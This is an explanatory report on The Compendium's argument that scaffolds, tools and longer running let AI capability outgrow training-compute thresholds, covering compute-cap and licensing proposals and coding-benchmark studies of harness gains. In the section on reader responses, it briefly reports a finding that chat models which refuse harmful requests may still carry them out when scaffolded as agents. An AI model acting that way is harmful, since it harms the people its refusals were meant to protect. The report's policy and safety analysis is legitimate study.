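# The Compendium's claim that tools and scaffolding let AI capability outgrow limits on training compute

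## What The Compendium argues about tools, scaffolds and compute

*The Compendium*, published online in 2024 by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, is about the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction. At the time, Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety research company where Alfour also worked, and Miotti belonged to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Governments have begun to use the amount of computation that went into training an AI model to decide whether legal duties apply to it. One argument attributed to *The Compendium* is that this amount is a poor guide to danger, because a finished model keeps gaining ability as people give it better instructions, tools and supporting software.

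Leahy, Alfour and colleagues wrote for readers with no technical background. They call the text a "living document" that they will keep revising, so quotations from it can go out of date. There is also a PDF edition, which is linked, and misdated to 2023, in the show notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), a podcast interview with Leahy and Alfour. Leahy gave his reasons for starting the project in another interview, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Gus Docker hosted the interview, which was recorded the day before the US presidential election and published on 22 November 2024. Leahy said the case for AI risk was scattered over blog posts and interviews and was often needlessly technical. He also wanted to criticise organisations that nobody had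 criticised clearly in public. The remarks on scaffolding that are relevant here are Leahy's own, though he called the document a team effort to which he had probably not contributed the most.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The parameters start random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text. Very large amounts of computation have been a key factor in recent progress, according to Keep the Future Human's *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*.

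Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. The unit is the FLOP, a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed. The computation used to run it is called inference compute, and is roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. If this model processes a million tokens on a long job, it uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, some 45 million times less than its training did.

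A post-training enhancement is any technique that makes a trained model more capable without repeating its main training. Some enhancements, such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on chosen examples), change the model's parameters slightly. Better prompts, access to a search engine or calculator, and scaffolds leave the parameters unchanged. A scaffold is software that prompts the model repeatedly, stores its notes, gives it tools and passes its outputs on to further steps.

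Suppose someone asks a model to repair a faulty program. Without a scaffold, the model can only suggest a fix. A scaffold is software that runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command to search the files. The software runs the search and adds the result to the next prompt. The model then writes a change, and the software applies it, runs the program's tests and sends back the error messages. The loop continues until the tests pass. The model's parameters don't change, but it receives the results of its attempts and can correct its mistakes. In a coding study from the State of AI report, changes to tools, context and feedback were enough to raise a model's success rate.

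Researchers compare such improvements with added training compute by using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve a model as much as the enhancement does. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a gain of 10 on certain mathematics and science tests for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model of similar scale without those steps would have needed ten times the training compute to do as well.

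Governments still had practical reasons for choosing training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that it correlates with models' capabilities and risks, that regulators can quantify it early in a model's life, and that outsiders can verify the figure. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a model falls under legal duties or a ban. Heim and Koessler recommend using such thresholds to identify models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny, which is a more limited use than measuring danger.

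### What the authors have said

The argument would most naturally appear in *The Compendium*'s chapter "The state of AI today" and its chapter on AI governance. The attributions here rely only on the authors' published summary, Leahy's interview, and a few sentences that readers quoted from the chapters when discussing the document.

The Compendium's summary does not mention tools, scaffolds or compute thresholds. It calls current governance efforts "ill-equipped to stop the race to AGI". By AGI, artificial general intelligence, The Compendium means in practice a system that can do every task a human can do on a computer. The criticism could cover compute thresholds, but The Compendium's reason for it is that the companies in the race have co-opted many of the efforts to govern them.

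The Compendium comes closer to this argument in a sentence that readers quoted. Criticising governments for waiting until dangerous capabilities appear before they act, it says that "the barrier to entry is low and quickly diminishing". This supports the argument if it means that any given level of ability is getting cheaper to reach. It is doubtful as a description of the most advanced models, because the cost of training them has kept rising.

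Leahy gives the argument in more detail in the interview. Docker asked how much ability comes from the techniques developers apply after a training run, such as scaffolding. Leahy answered that they make up "the difference between AGI and chatbot, basically". Leahy thought developers were still building scaffolds poorly, in ways they would soon fix, because the range of possible designs is large and people had been exploring it for only a couple of years. Leahy also thought that someone who "knew how to do scaffolding correctly" could get all the way to AGI with a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Leahy often jokes that AGI will turn out to be some future GPT model plus "a thousand lines of Python".

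This argument rests on Leahy's view that general intelligence is a bundle of smaller abilities, with no special ingredient beyond them. A chief executive's work, for instance, breaks down into talking to people, reasoning about products, making decisions and writing things down. Chatbots could already do many of these tasks, but they lacked longer memory and the ability to stay coherent over a long job. On this view, scaffolds matter so much because stored notes and repeated prompting supply both from outside the model.

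Leahy also expected inference compute to matter more. If a model doesn't work out an answer when someone asks, its developers must have built the answer in beforehand, which takes more resources because they have to provide for every possible question. Leahy compared this to writing down every possible sorted list instead of writing one short program that sorts.

Leahy offered little evidence for this, giving no measurements and citing only the experience of watching people who are very good at prompting get results from models that seemed impossible. The claim about GPT-4 is a conjecture by someone who knows the systems well. GPT-4 is also a weaker example of a model escaping regulation than it first appears. Outside estimates put its training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have been above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 when it was new. An equally good model would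 fall below that threshold only once developers had learned to train it with less than half the computation, and that would take better training methods, which are separate from scaffolds.

### The argument step by step

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. What a model can do depends on its training compute, but also on how people prompt it, which tools and scaffold they give it, and how long they let it run.
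2. These other inputs are cheap next to training, and people can add them after training has ended.
3. A compute threshold covers training operations and leaves the other inputs out.
4. Therefore a model that lies under the threshold can become as dangerous as the models that the threshold was meant to catch.

Leahy's interview supports the claims that AI capability has several sources and that some of them take little compute and come after initial training. Thresholds on training compute exclude these sources almost by definition, with the small exception that regulators may add fine-tuning compute to the total. The inference that this is dangerous is a reconstruction. Leahy did not mention thresholds in the passage on scaffolding.

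An invented case shows the inference at work. A law sets a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and a company trains the model from the earlier calculation, at 9 × 10^24. The model is legal. Someone then adds an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, and the model performs like one with

5 × 9 × 10^24 = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

of training behind it, four and a half times the limit. The official figure is still 9 × 10^24. In general, if *C* is a model's training compute, *L* the limit and *G* the gain, the model performs like one above the limit whenever *G* is greater than *L*/*C*. For this model a gain of 1.12 would already do it. A model at 10^24 FLOP would need a gain of more than 10, and one at 10^23 a gain of more than 100.

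The comparison holds only for the tests on which the gain was measured. A scaffold that makes a model repair programs as well as one five times larger may not improve its knowledge of chemistry, so the enhanced model is not equivalent to the larger one. The same scaffold will usually also improve models above the limit. With scaffolding, the threshold no longer corresponds to a fixed level of ability.

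One could draw either a weak conclusion or a much stronger one from this. The weak conclusion is that a compute threshold is not enough by itself, so regulators need to revise it or also assess models in other ways. A stronger reading is that no compute threshold can put an upper limit on danger, whatever level regulators choose.

The arithmetic supports only the weak conclusion. If regulators want no model to perform better than an unenhanced one trained with 10^25 FLOP, and they know that enhancements never give more than a factor of 5, they can set the limit at 2 × 10^24 FLOP to achieve this. The strong conclusion also requires that the gains have no ceiling, that nobody can estimate the ceiling in advance, or that a limit low enough to be safe would restrict so much harmless work that no government would keep it. Any of these might be true, but none follows from the four steps.

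The authors' texts support the weak conclusion. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Miotti that proposes compute limits, noted a year before *The Compendium* that new techniques regularly "make AI systems more powerful at a given level of compute". It proposes keeping the limits and updating them. Neither the summary nor the interview contains the strong conclusion. The closest is Leahy's guess that one could probably build AGI with the compute used for GPT-3, the 2020 model, or even less. GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of a 10^25 limit, so if the guess is right, such a limit would not prevent AGI from being built that way. But the guess depends on training algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, so it doesn't support a claim about tools and scaffolds.

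The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* independently reaches another version of the weak conclusion. Its concern is that developers will shift extra computation from training models to running them, and that this could undermine rules based on training compute.

### "Resources, not insights"

One line in The Compendium's summary seems to conflict with its claim that tools and scaffolding let AI capability outgrow limits on training compute. The Compendium says AI progress follows a brute-force approach that is "bottlenecked by resources, not insights". If resources set the pace, and compute is one of the main ones, then a limit on training compute should hold back capability, and clever software around a smaller model should not matter much.

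The two statements are consistent because The Compendium contrasts resources with research breakthroughs. Docker, putting the document's point to Leahy, listed data, compute, talent and investment on one side and deep research breakthroughs on the other. A scaffold is ordinary programming, not a breakthrough. Leahy talks about it that way, saying that what separated the models of 2024 from AGI was "more of an engineering problem", much as a lump of uranium looks harmless until engineers work on it. On this reading, money and computation produce the trained model, cheap engineering then brings out ability that training has already put there, and neither stage requires a scientific discovery.

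Leahy also argues that GPT-2 (2019) could probably not reach AGI "no matter how hard you poke it", and that GPT-3 probably could not either. Enhancements, then, multiply what training has produced but cannot replace it. Below some amount of training, no scaffold helps, at least with present methods, and this is a considerable concession to anyone who wants to regulate by training compute.

Leahy's claim about resources is in some tension with other remarks. Leahy also said that it was "already possible to build AGI with just the current tools" for anyone who knew how, and that knowledge sounds very much like an insight. Leahy is also fairly sure that there are undiscovered algorithms up to a million times more efficient than deep learning, the method behind present models. If so, insight could replace resources almost entirely. Leahy reconciles these views by separating what is possible from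 what is likely. Leahy expects companies to scale up further, gather more data and do normal engineering, and expects the first AGI to be clumsy and use a billion times more resources than it strictly needs. The claim about resources describes this approach, which companies are already taking. Nobody is known to have found the other routes to AGI, which Leahy's remarks about laptops and lucky hackers describe. A limit on training compute would obstruct the companies' current approach, which is a reason to have one, but it would presumably also make people look harder for the other routes.

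## What Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed, and how readers responded

Some of The Compendium's authors had proposed limits on training compute before they wrote it, and ControlAI continued to propose them afterwards. They saw the growing power of prompts and tools as a reason to revise the limits and add other rules rather than drop the limits. These proposals may not represent all five authors, because one of them, answering a reader's question about government jobs, thought the others held different views on governance.

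### The compute caps of 2023

In October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in the UK, Miotti's *Taking control* called on governments to ban the training of any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, except at one international laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) described this laboratory, which would have a monopoly on advanced AI development. A month later, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turned the cap into a draft treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits Akash Wasil as co-author of both *Taking control* and the treaty. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy also called for "a moratorium on frontier AI runs" by means of a compute cap.

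The draft treaty also has a lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Developers of models between the two thresholds would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Nobody could develop, deploy, transfer, possess or use a model above 10^24 FLOP. By outside estimates, GPT-4 was trained with about twenty times that much compute, so the treaty would have banned a model that the public was already using.

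Miotti expected the cap to weaken with time. Article III of the treaty states that dangerous AI will need less compute as methods improve, and one of its examples is "the discovery of new prompting techniques". This is the premise of the argument about scaffolds, in a document that proposes a compute cap. The remedy is for the member states to meet in Geneva at least once a year and review the threshold. Because the ban covers possession and use, a lower threshold would also outlaw models that companies had already trained, though it would be hard to enforce against models whose parameters people had downloaded. (*Taking control* gets the trade-off backwards, warning that a threshold set too *low* would let others develop AGI outside the laboratory.)

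A new prompt can spread in days, so a year is a long time to wait. *Taking control* partly addresses this delay with its emergency plans. Governments would hold regular drills, and one suggested scenario is a new prompting technique that lets ChatGPT's users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks. Officials would contact OpenAI and arrange to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Nobody has retrained the model in this scenario, so a rule about training could not have covered the change. The drill instead relies on cutting off access to the model, which is possible only while a company controls that access.

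Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the limits of revision more openly. Their proposed moratorium requires compute to remain a strong proxy for how advanced a model is. They write that if advanced models keep getting smaller and cheaper to build, a compute threshold "may become unviable". They would respond by lowering the threshold over time and having an agency check that developers follow the best safety methods. This works only while most ordinary computing stays well below the threshold.

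Part of the case for still relying on compute is the weakness of the main alternative, in which companies test models for dangerous capabilities and act on the results. *Taking control* argues that people regularly discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it, so a model can pass its tests and turn out to be dangerous later. Such late discoveries also count against compute thresholds, but they count more heavily against tests, which are supposed to measure the ability directly. Hausenloy and colleagues add that compute is physical and easy to detect, and that cloud providers already track the size of training runs. A compute limit is imprecise, but it applies early, so it may well suit someone who wants to intervene before a dangerous model exists better than unreliable tests that come later.

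The cap would allow GPT-3 and ban GPT-4. This also fits Leahy's later guesses about which models a good scaffold could turn into AGI, although Miotti did not derive the cap from them. A model trained at the cap would need a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to match an unenhanced GPT-4. Better training methods would shrink that margin even if scaffolds did not.

The treaty separately bans AGI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they use. A scaffold that turned a small model into an AGI would therefore violate the treaty even if the model were far below the compute cap. The compute threshold was meant to identify such systems in advance, and the ban itself includes no way to do this.

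### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, came out shortly before The Compendium. It's the main statement of ControlAI's policy, and its first aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Countries would first pass national laws, then set up international institutions to keep rival states from breaking the arrangement, and only then work towards powerful AI under human control.

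*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) summarises the plan as a licensing system based on compute thresholds, together with bans on dangerous capabilities and a requirement that developers justify the safety of their systems. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and co-authors prefer training compute to parameter count because regulators can monitor it more easily. They also seem to see some promise in measuring the amount and quality of training data, but leave that to future work.

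The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems comes closest to a rule about scaffolds. When the authors presented the plan on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader objected that this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that it applies only to "found systems", which are systems produced by mathematical optimisation, and not to code that humans write. Training is a form of optimisation, so language models are found systems. Another reader pointed out that the definition would therefore cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

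The exchange did not cover how the exemption affects scaffolds. People write most scaffolds by hand. A programmer is not a found system, so this ban would not apply to a programmer who improves a scaffold, however much more capable the result was. It would apply if a language model wrote the better scaffold. The ban therefore covers AI speeding up its own development, but not the ordinary engineering that Leahy expects to close the gap between chatbots and AGI.

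Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does not easily block progress in algorithms. A later critic, who asked how the plan would fare in China, said a laboratory could train several models below the threshold, merge them and deploy something much more capable, or spend heavily on inference compute. These criticisms are close to the argument that people attribute to The Compendium, but they count against a plan by one of its authors.

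### Conjecture's own bet on scaffolds

Conjecture worked on the technical side of the same idea and, in late 2024, about a month after The Compendium, published a roadmap for what it calls cognitive software. The approach comes from an earlier proposal, Cognitive Emulation (CoEm), which Hausenloy and colleagues describe as an attempt to build predictably limited systems by mimicking human-like processes. Engineers write as much of a system as they can in ordinary code and give the language model small, bounded tasks within it.

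In this report's terms that is a scaffold, but one that engineers design mainly to make the model predictable, with capability a secondary aim. Leahy told readers that the plan was to stay below AGI, in the hope that developers would not reach dangerous capabilities without noticing and could decide not to build a system whose behaviour they couldn't ensure. The approach also had a practical motive, because Conjecture could not afford the computers to train its own models from scratch and so concentrated on fine-tuning existing ones. The company was committing its own research to methods that a training threshold mostly doesn't cover. This shows that Leahy sincerely believed in those methods, but it doesn't measure what they can do.

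The same methods could make AI more dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues warned in 2023 that safety researchers might find ways to get a given level of ability from smaller models, and that others could then use those techniques to make the largest models much more capable. They wanted researchers to vet such work before sharing it. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy discussed both CoEm and AutoGPT, an early scaffold. According to a second-hand summary in *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Leahy warned there that even a bounded tool could be dangerous if someone removed its limits or put it in an open-ended agentic loop.

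One reader of the roadmap argued that developers often give up the ability to understand a system in order to make it more capable, and that with so much to gain, it would be risky to count on governments to prevent this. Leahy agreed that the choice was political, and replied that all technical research would be irrelevant without some mechanism to stop reckless developers. Leahy gave this as the reason for also working with ControlAI. Even in Leahy's view, then, Conjecture's method does not replace legal limits.

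### Licences and an outright ban

ControlAI worked out its licensing system in more detail in a policy brief that was online by May 2025. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- A training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, which requires a detailed plan for managing risks and for shutting the model down.
- A compute licence for data centres and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are.
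- An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application significantly raises the model's capabilities.

The 2023 cap banned training runs above it. The first threshold is ten times higher, and developers may exceed it with permission. The compute licence starts at roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. At full speed, a data centre of that size would need 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The licence would therefore also cover hardware that companies use mainly to run models, but it doesn't limit how long they may run a model or what scaffold they may put around it.

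The application licence covers enhancements, so a company that fitted a licensed model with a much better scaffold would have to go back to the regulator. In the US edition, ControlAI also asks applicants to declare the purposes and sectors for which they will use the model. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a significant upgrade, which brings back the capability tests that Miotti distrusted. The licence also covers only applications of *licensed* models. The hypothetical model from the previous section, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, needs no training licence, so a scaffold that multiplied its effective compute by five would not need an application licence either.

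For cases like this, ControlAI relies on a list of prohibited capabilities that also applies to models below the thresholds. AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks or improve other AI systems, and developers may not build systems for which nobody can make a robust safety argument. A system also must not be able to access outside systems or networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. This last rule would let a regulator forbid a dangerous combination of model and tools regardless of the model's training compute. It is the most direct answer to the scaffolding argument in any of these proposals, but to use it the regulator would have to know that the combination exists.

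By 2026 Leahy had stopped running Conjecture and become ControlAI's US director. On the Modern CTO Podcast, Leahy discussed why the safest course might be to ban superintelligence outright. The 2023 treaty already included such a ban alongside its compute cap. A ban on superintelligence applies however a system gained its abilities, so it also covers those gained through scaffolding. Enforcing it still requires some warning that a developer is getting close, and large training runs are among the few signs that outsiders can see.

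### What readers made of The Compendium

Leahy and colleagues asked readers to say where the argument lost them, and many did. Hardly anyone discussed scaffolding, and nobody in the main exchanges addressed the claim that it lets AI capability outgrow limits on training compute, though two exchanges came close to the subject.

In the first, a reader doubted The Compendium's description of current safety training as whack-a-mole, which removes bad behaviour without fixing its cause. The reader suggested that models do learn to avoid bad behaviour in general. A researcher replied with three new papers, including one of their own, which found that the safeguards of chat models carry over poorly to agents built from them. A model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still do it when it has the tools. The first reader answered that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still refused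 in 85% of cases, and suspected that weaker models failed to understand the consequences of their actions. If the researcher is right, a scaffold can also make a model more dangerous by weakening its safeguards while its ability stays the same, and a compute threshold would miss that too.

In the second exchange, a reader responded to the sentence on the falling "barrier to entry". The reader thought the falling cost of reaching a given level of capability matters less than it sounds, because the riskiest time is when somebody first reaches that level and nobody has experience with it. This is a good reason to watch the largest training runs even if smaller models later catch up. The argument is weaker for abilities such as helping to make a weapon, where each additional person with access adds to the danger.

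Several corrections concerned resource figures. The Compendium had said that data centres training modern AI can use as much electricity as 1,000 average US households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as 121,000 households. The authors promised to check the calculation and update the text. The correction slightly strengthens the case for compute limits, since such a cluster is much harder to hide than the original figure suggests.

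Another figure had exaggerated how fast training gets cheaper. The document compared the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with a price of $20 today, but the first number was for the full model and the second was for a version less than a tenth the size. Training the full model now costs about $250, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 170, not 2,150. The authors admitted the mix-up and fairly said that their point still stood. But the saving comes from cheaper training, so it is not evidence about tools or scaffolds. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the only comment under the authors' post questioned another cost figure, the price of training "per 1m tokens", which means little without the model's size.

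Readers most often complained about the chapters on catastrophe and AI safety. They found plenty of analogies, such as humans driving other species to extinction, but no detailed argument that very powerful AI would kill everyone. One suggested that the summary should admit this. The authors replied that they had heard the same complaint from several people, more often from very technical readers, and were working on better arguments.

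## How much a fixed model gains from tools, scaffolds and longer running

The year before *The Compendium* appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured the gains from scaffolds and other enhancements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed papers on web browsing, prompting, agents and similar techniques, and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20.

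### The estimates of 2023

Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could use a translation system.

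The other results were just as uneven:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, about 2 on others | 5 to 50 |
| A prompt to reason step by step | About 9 on some mathematics tests, less on others | Up to 10 |
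| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 1 |

Where an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. The other enhancements mainly use extra compute each time someone runs the model.

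The LATS result is the closest in the survey to Leahy's claim. LATS is a scaffold that has the model try several actions, test the code it has written, reflect on failures and return to more promising branches. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 had probably taken ten times as much training compute. The scaffold therefore made up for a generation of models, but on short exercises where the software can test the code by running it. Most other scaffolds had too little data to estimate a gain.

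These numbers are rough. The researchers behind each technique may have picked benchmarks that favored it, and there were often only two or three model sizes to compare. Fitting a straight line to so few points gave a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of mathematical fine-tuning and majority voting, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. A large gain can also mean that extra training does little to improve scores on a particular test. The ratio is meaningless when the bare model can't do the task at all, as with playing Minecraft or running a chemistry robot, though scaffolds arguably matter most for such tasks. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning with more recent models.

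### Better scaffolds around the same model

Much of the later evidence comes from coding, because automatic tests can score the results. A common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Researchers in this field usually call the scaffold a harness. They report results in percentage points instead of compute-equivalent gains, so the results don't translate directly into training compute.

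Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, describes a controlled study in which changes to the tools, context and feedback of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with its parameters unchanged. Benaich does not name the study, but it is very probably *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which compares a minimal, an improved and a full scaffold on GLM-5.1 and two other models. The full scaffold checks every step and flags test commands that tested nothing, edits that failed and fixes that broke something else, so the model can correct them before it submits. GLM-5.1 used fewer tokens in the full scaffold than in the minimal one, 24.5 million against 29.7 million, so longer running doesn't explain the gain. The cost still rose from $12.54 to $21.39. With only 100 tasks, a few of the 13 points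 could be due to chance.

Other groups have let AI agents revise the scaffold over several rounds. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that ten rounds raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The finished scaffold also carried over to models from three other families. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 9.2 points on SWE-bench Verified over a scaffold that offered only a command line. The search used only 50 tasks, so the gain did not come simply from memorising the benchmark.

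The largest jump is in *Self-Harness* (2026), where GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%, apparently on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps. The new scaffold added small instructions that required the model to read every page of a list before changing anything and clarified which tasks called for an action and which for an answer. GLM-5 could evidently do the errands already but kept failing for reasons a programmer could fix. On SWE-bench Verified, the same method raised another model, MiniMax M2.5, only from 46.0% to 52.5%.

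Most of these gains are measured from a bare starting point, which makes them look bigger. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), five rounds of automated harness revision raised GLM-5.3's average score on five benchmarks from 53.75% to 59.01%. That is about the same as the 58.88% the model reached with Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding scaffold. However, *TransHarness* (2026) reports improvements on top of mature scaffolds.

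### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged in 2025 that scaffolds had added very little to general autonomous software engineering. Several comparisons from the autumn of 2026 support this, at least for scaffolds that already work.

In the most careful comparison of scaffolds, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and little else. They also reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that earlier comparisons had mostly left out. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with no change. Changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks,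 depending on the scaffold, while the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved between 10 and 15. On the easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models.

Liu and Han did find effects in particular pairings of scaffold and model. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it does not prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The scaffolds had the largest effect on cost, which varied by a factor of three to four for one model.

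Other benchmarks show similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three scaffolds on 642 tasks. For two of its three models, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, and it was 1.7 points. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tests whether models perform better in their own companies' scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Claude Code. There were 53 tasks, so the differences were one task for GPT-5.6 Sol and three for Claude Opus 5.

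But mini-SWE-agent is still a scaffold, and none of these comparisons includes a model without one. The first working loop may well add a great deal, as Leahy said of the step from chatbot to agent, while elaborate scaffolds add little to a simple one. That small further gain fits poorly with Leahy's other expectation, that developers were building scaffolds badly and would gain much by building them well. Liu and Han review a study of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, which brought no significant improvement with a fixed model and nearly doubled its token use.

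Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, is more optimistic and thinks that existing models are "severely underutilized" and that the field's benchmarks are badly suited to showing it. Zhang proposes a scaffold in which a model calls itself recursively, so that it can work through inputs of almost any length. The essay offers no data, but the coding comparisons can't refute Zhang's view, because their scaffolds are variations on much the same loop.

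### Weak models, strong models and combined gains

A model may need a certain level of ability before it benefits from a scaffold. In *HarnessX* (2026), automatic revision raised GPT-5.4 from 45% to a peak of 64% on 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the small model Qwen3.5-9B made no lasting gain. It failed to act on the better instructions. GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, likewise gained only 1.93 points in the self-evolving scaffold, which may be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning also usually helped larger models more in the 2023 survey.

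Above that level the pattern can reverse. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold whose parts could be switched on and off, using four models in 176 settings. A written plan that the model keeps updating helped weaker models solve more tasks, because it kept them running long enough to attempt an edit. For stronger models, the plan mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using the command line, while the others performed well without them.

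Published scores for Anthropic's models fit this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists each model's SWE-bench Verified results in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and in Anthropic's own, more elaborate one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and 63.7%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.9% and 72.7%, and the Opus 4 and 4.5 models, which share an entry, scored 76.8% and 80.9%. The advantage of Anthropic's scaffold shrank from about 11 points to 4. Sonnet 4 in mini-SWE-agent also scored higher than 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's scaffold. However, the test conditions differed, and a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve.

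Scaffolds also help with limits other than reasoning ability, such as a short context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens, which is small for a long coding job. A harness that shortened old tool results and responded when the model got stuck raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, results with and without these changes were close, so a developer who widens the window already gets most of that gain.

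Separate gains don't simply multiply, partly because two enhancements may fix the same failure, in which case the second adds nothing. In one case from the 2023 survey, the developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps left it the same or slightly lower. Together, the techniques improved performance about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues left open how much enhancements could provide in total, and the later coding studies haven't settled it.

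### Letting the model run longer

Using more inference compute is a separate way to get more from a model. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and others think it could undermine rules based on training compute. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, tested the idea on public benchmark results in 2026.

In his main example, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. A tenfold cut in training compute therefore required about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the analysis gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25. Models trained with less compute also tend to be smaller and use less computation per token, so the computation used to run them probably rose by less than a factor of 14.

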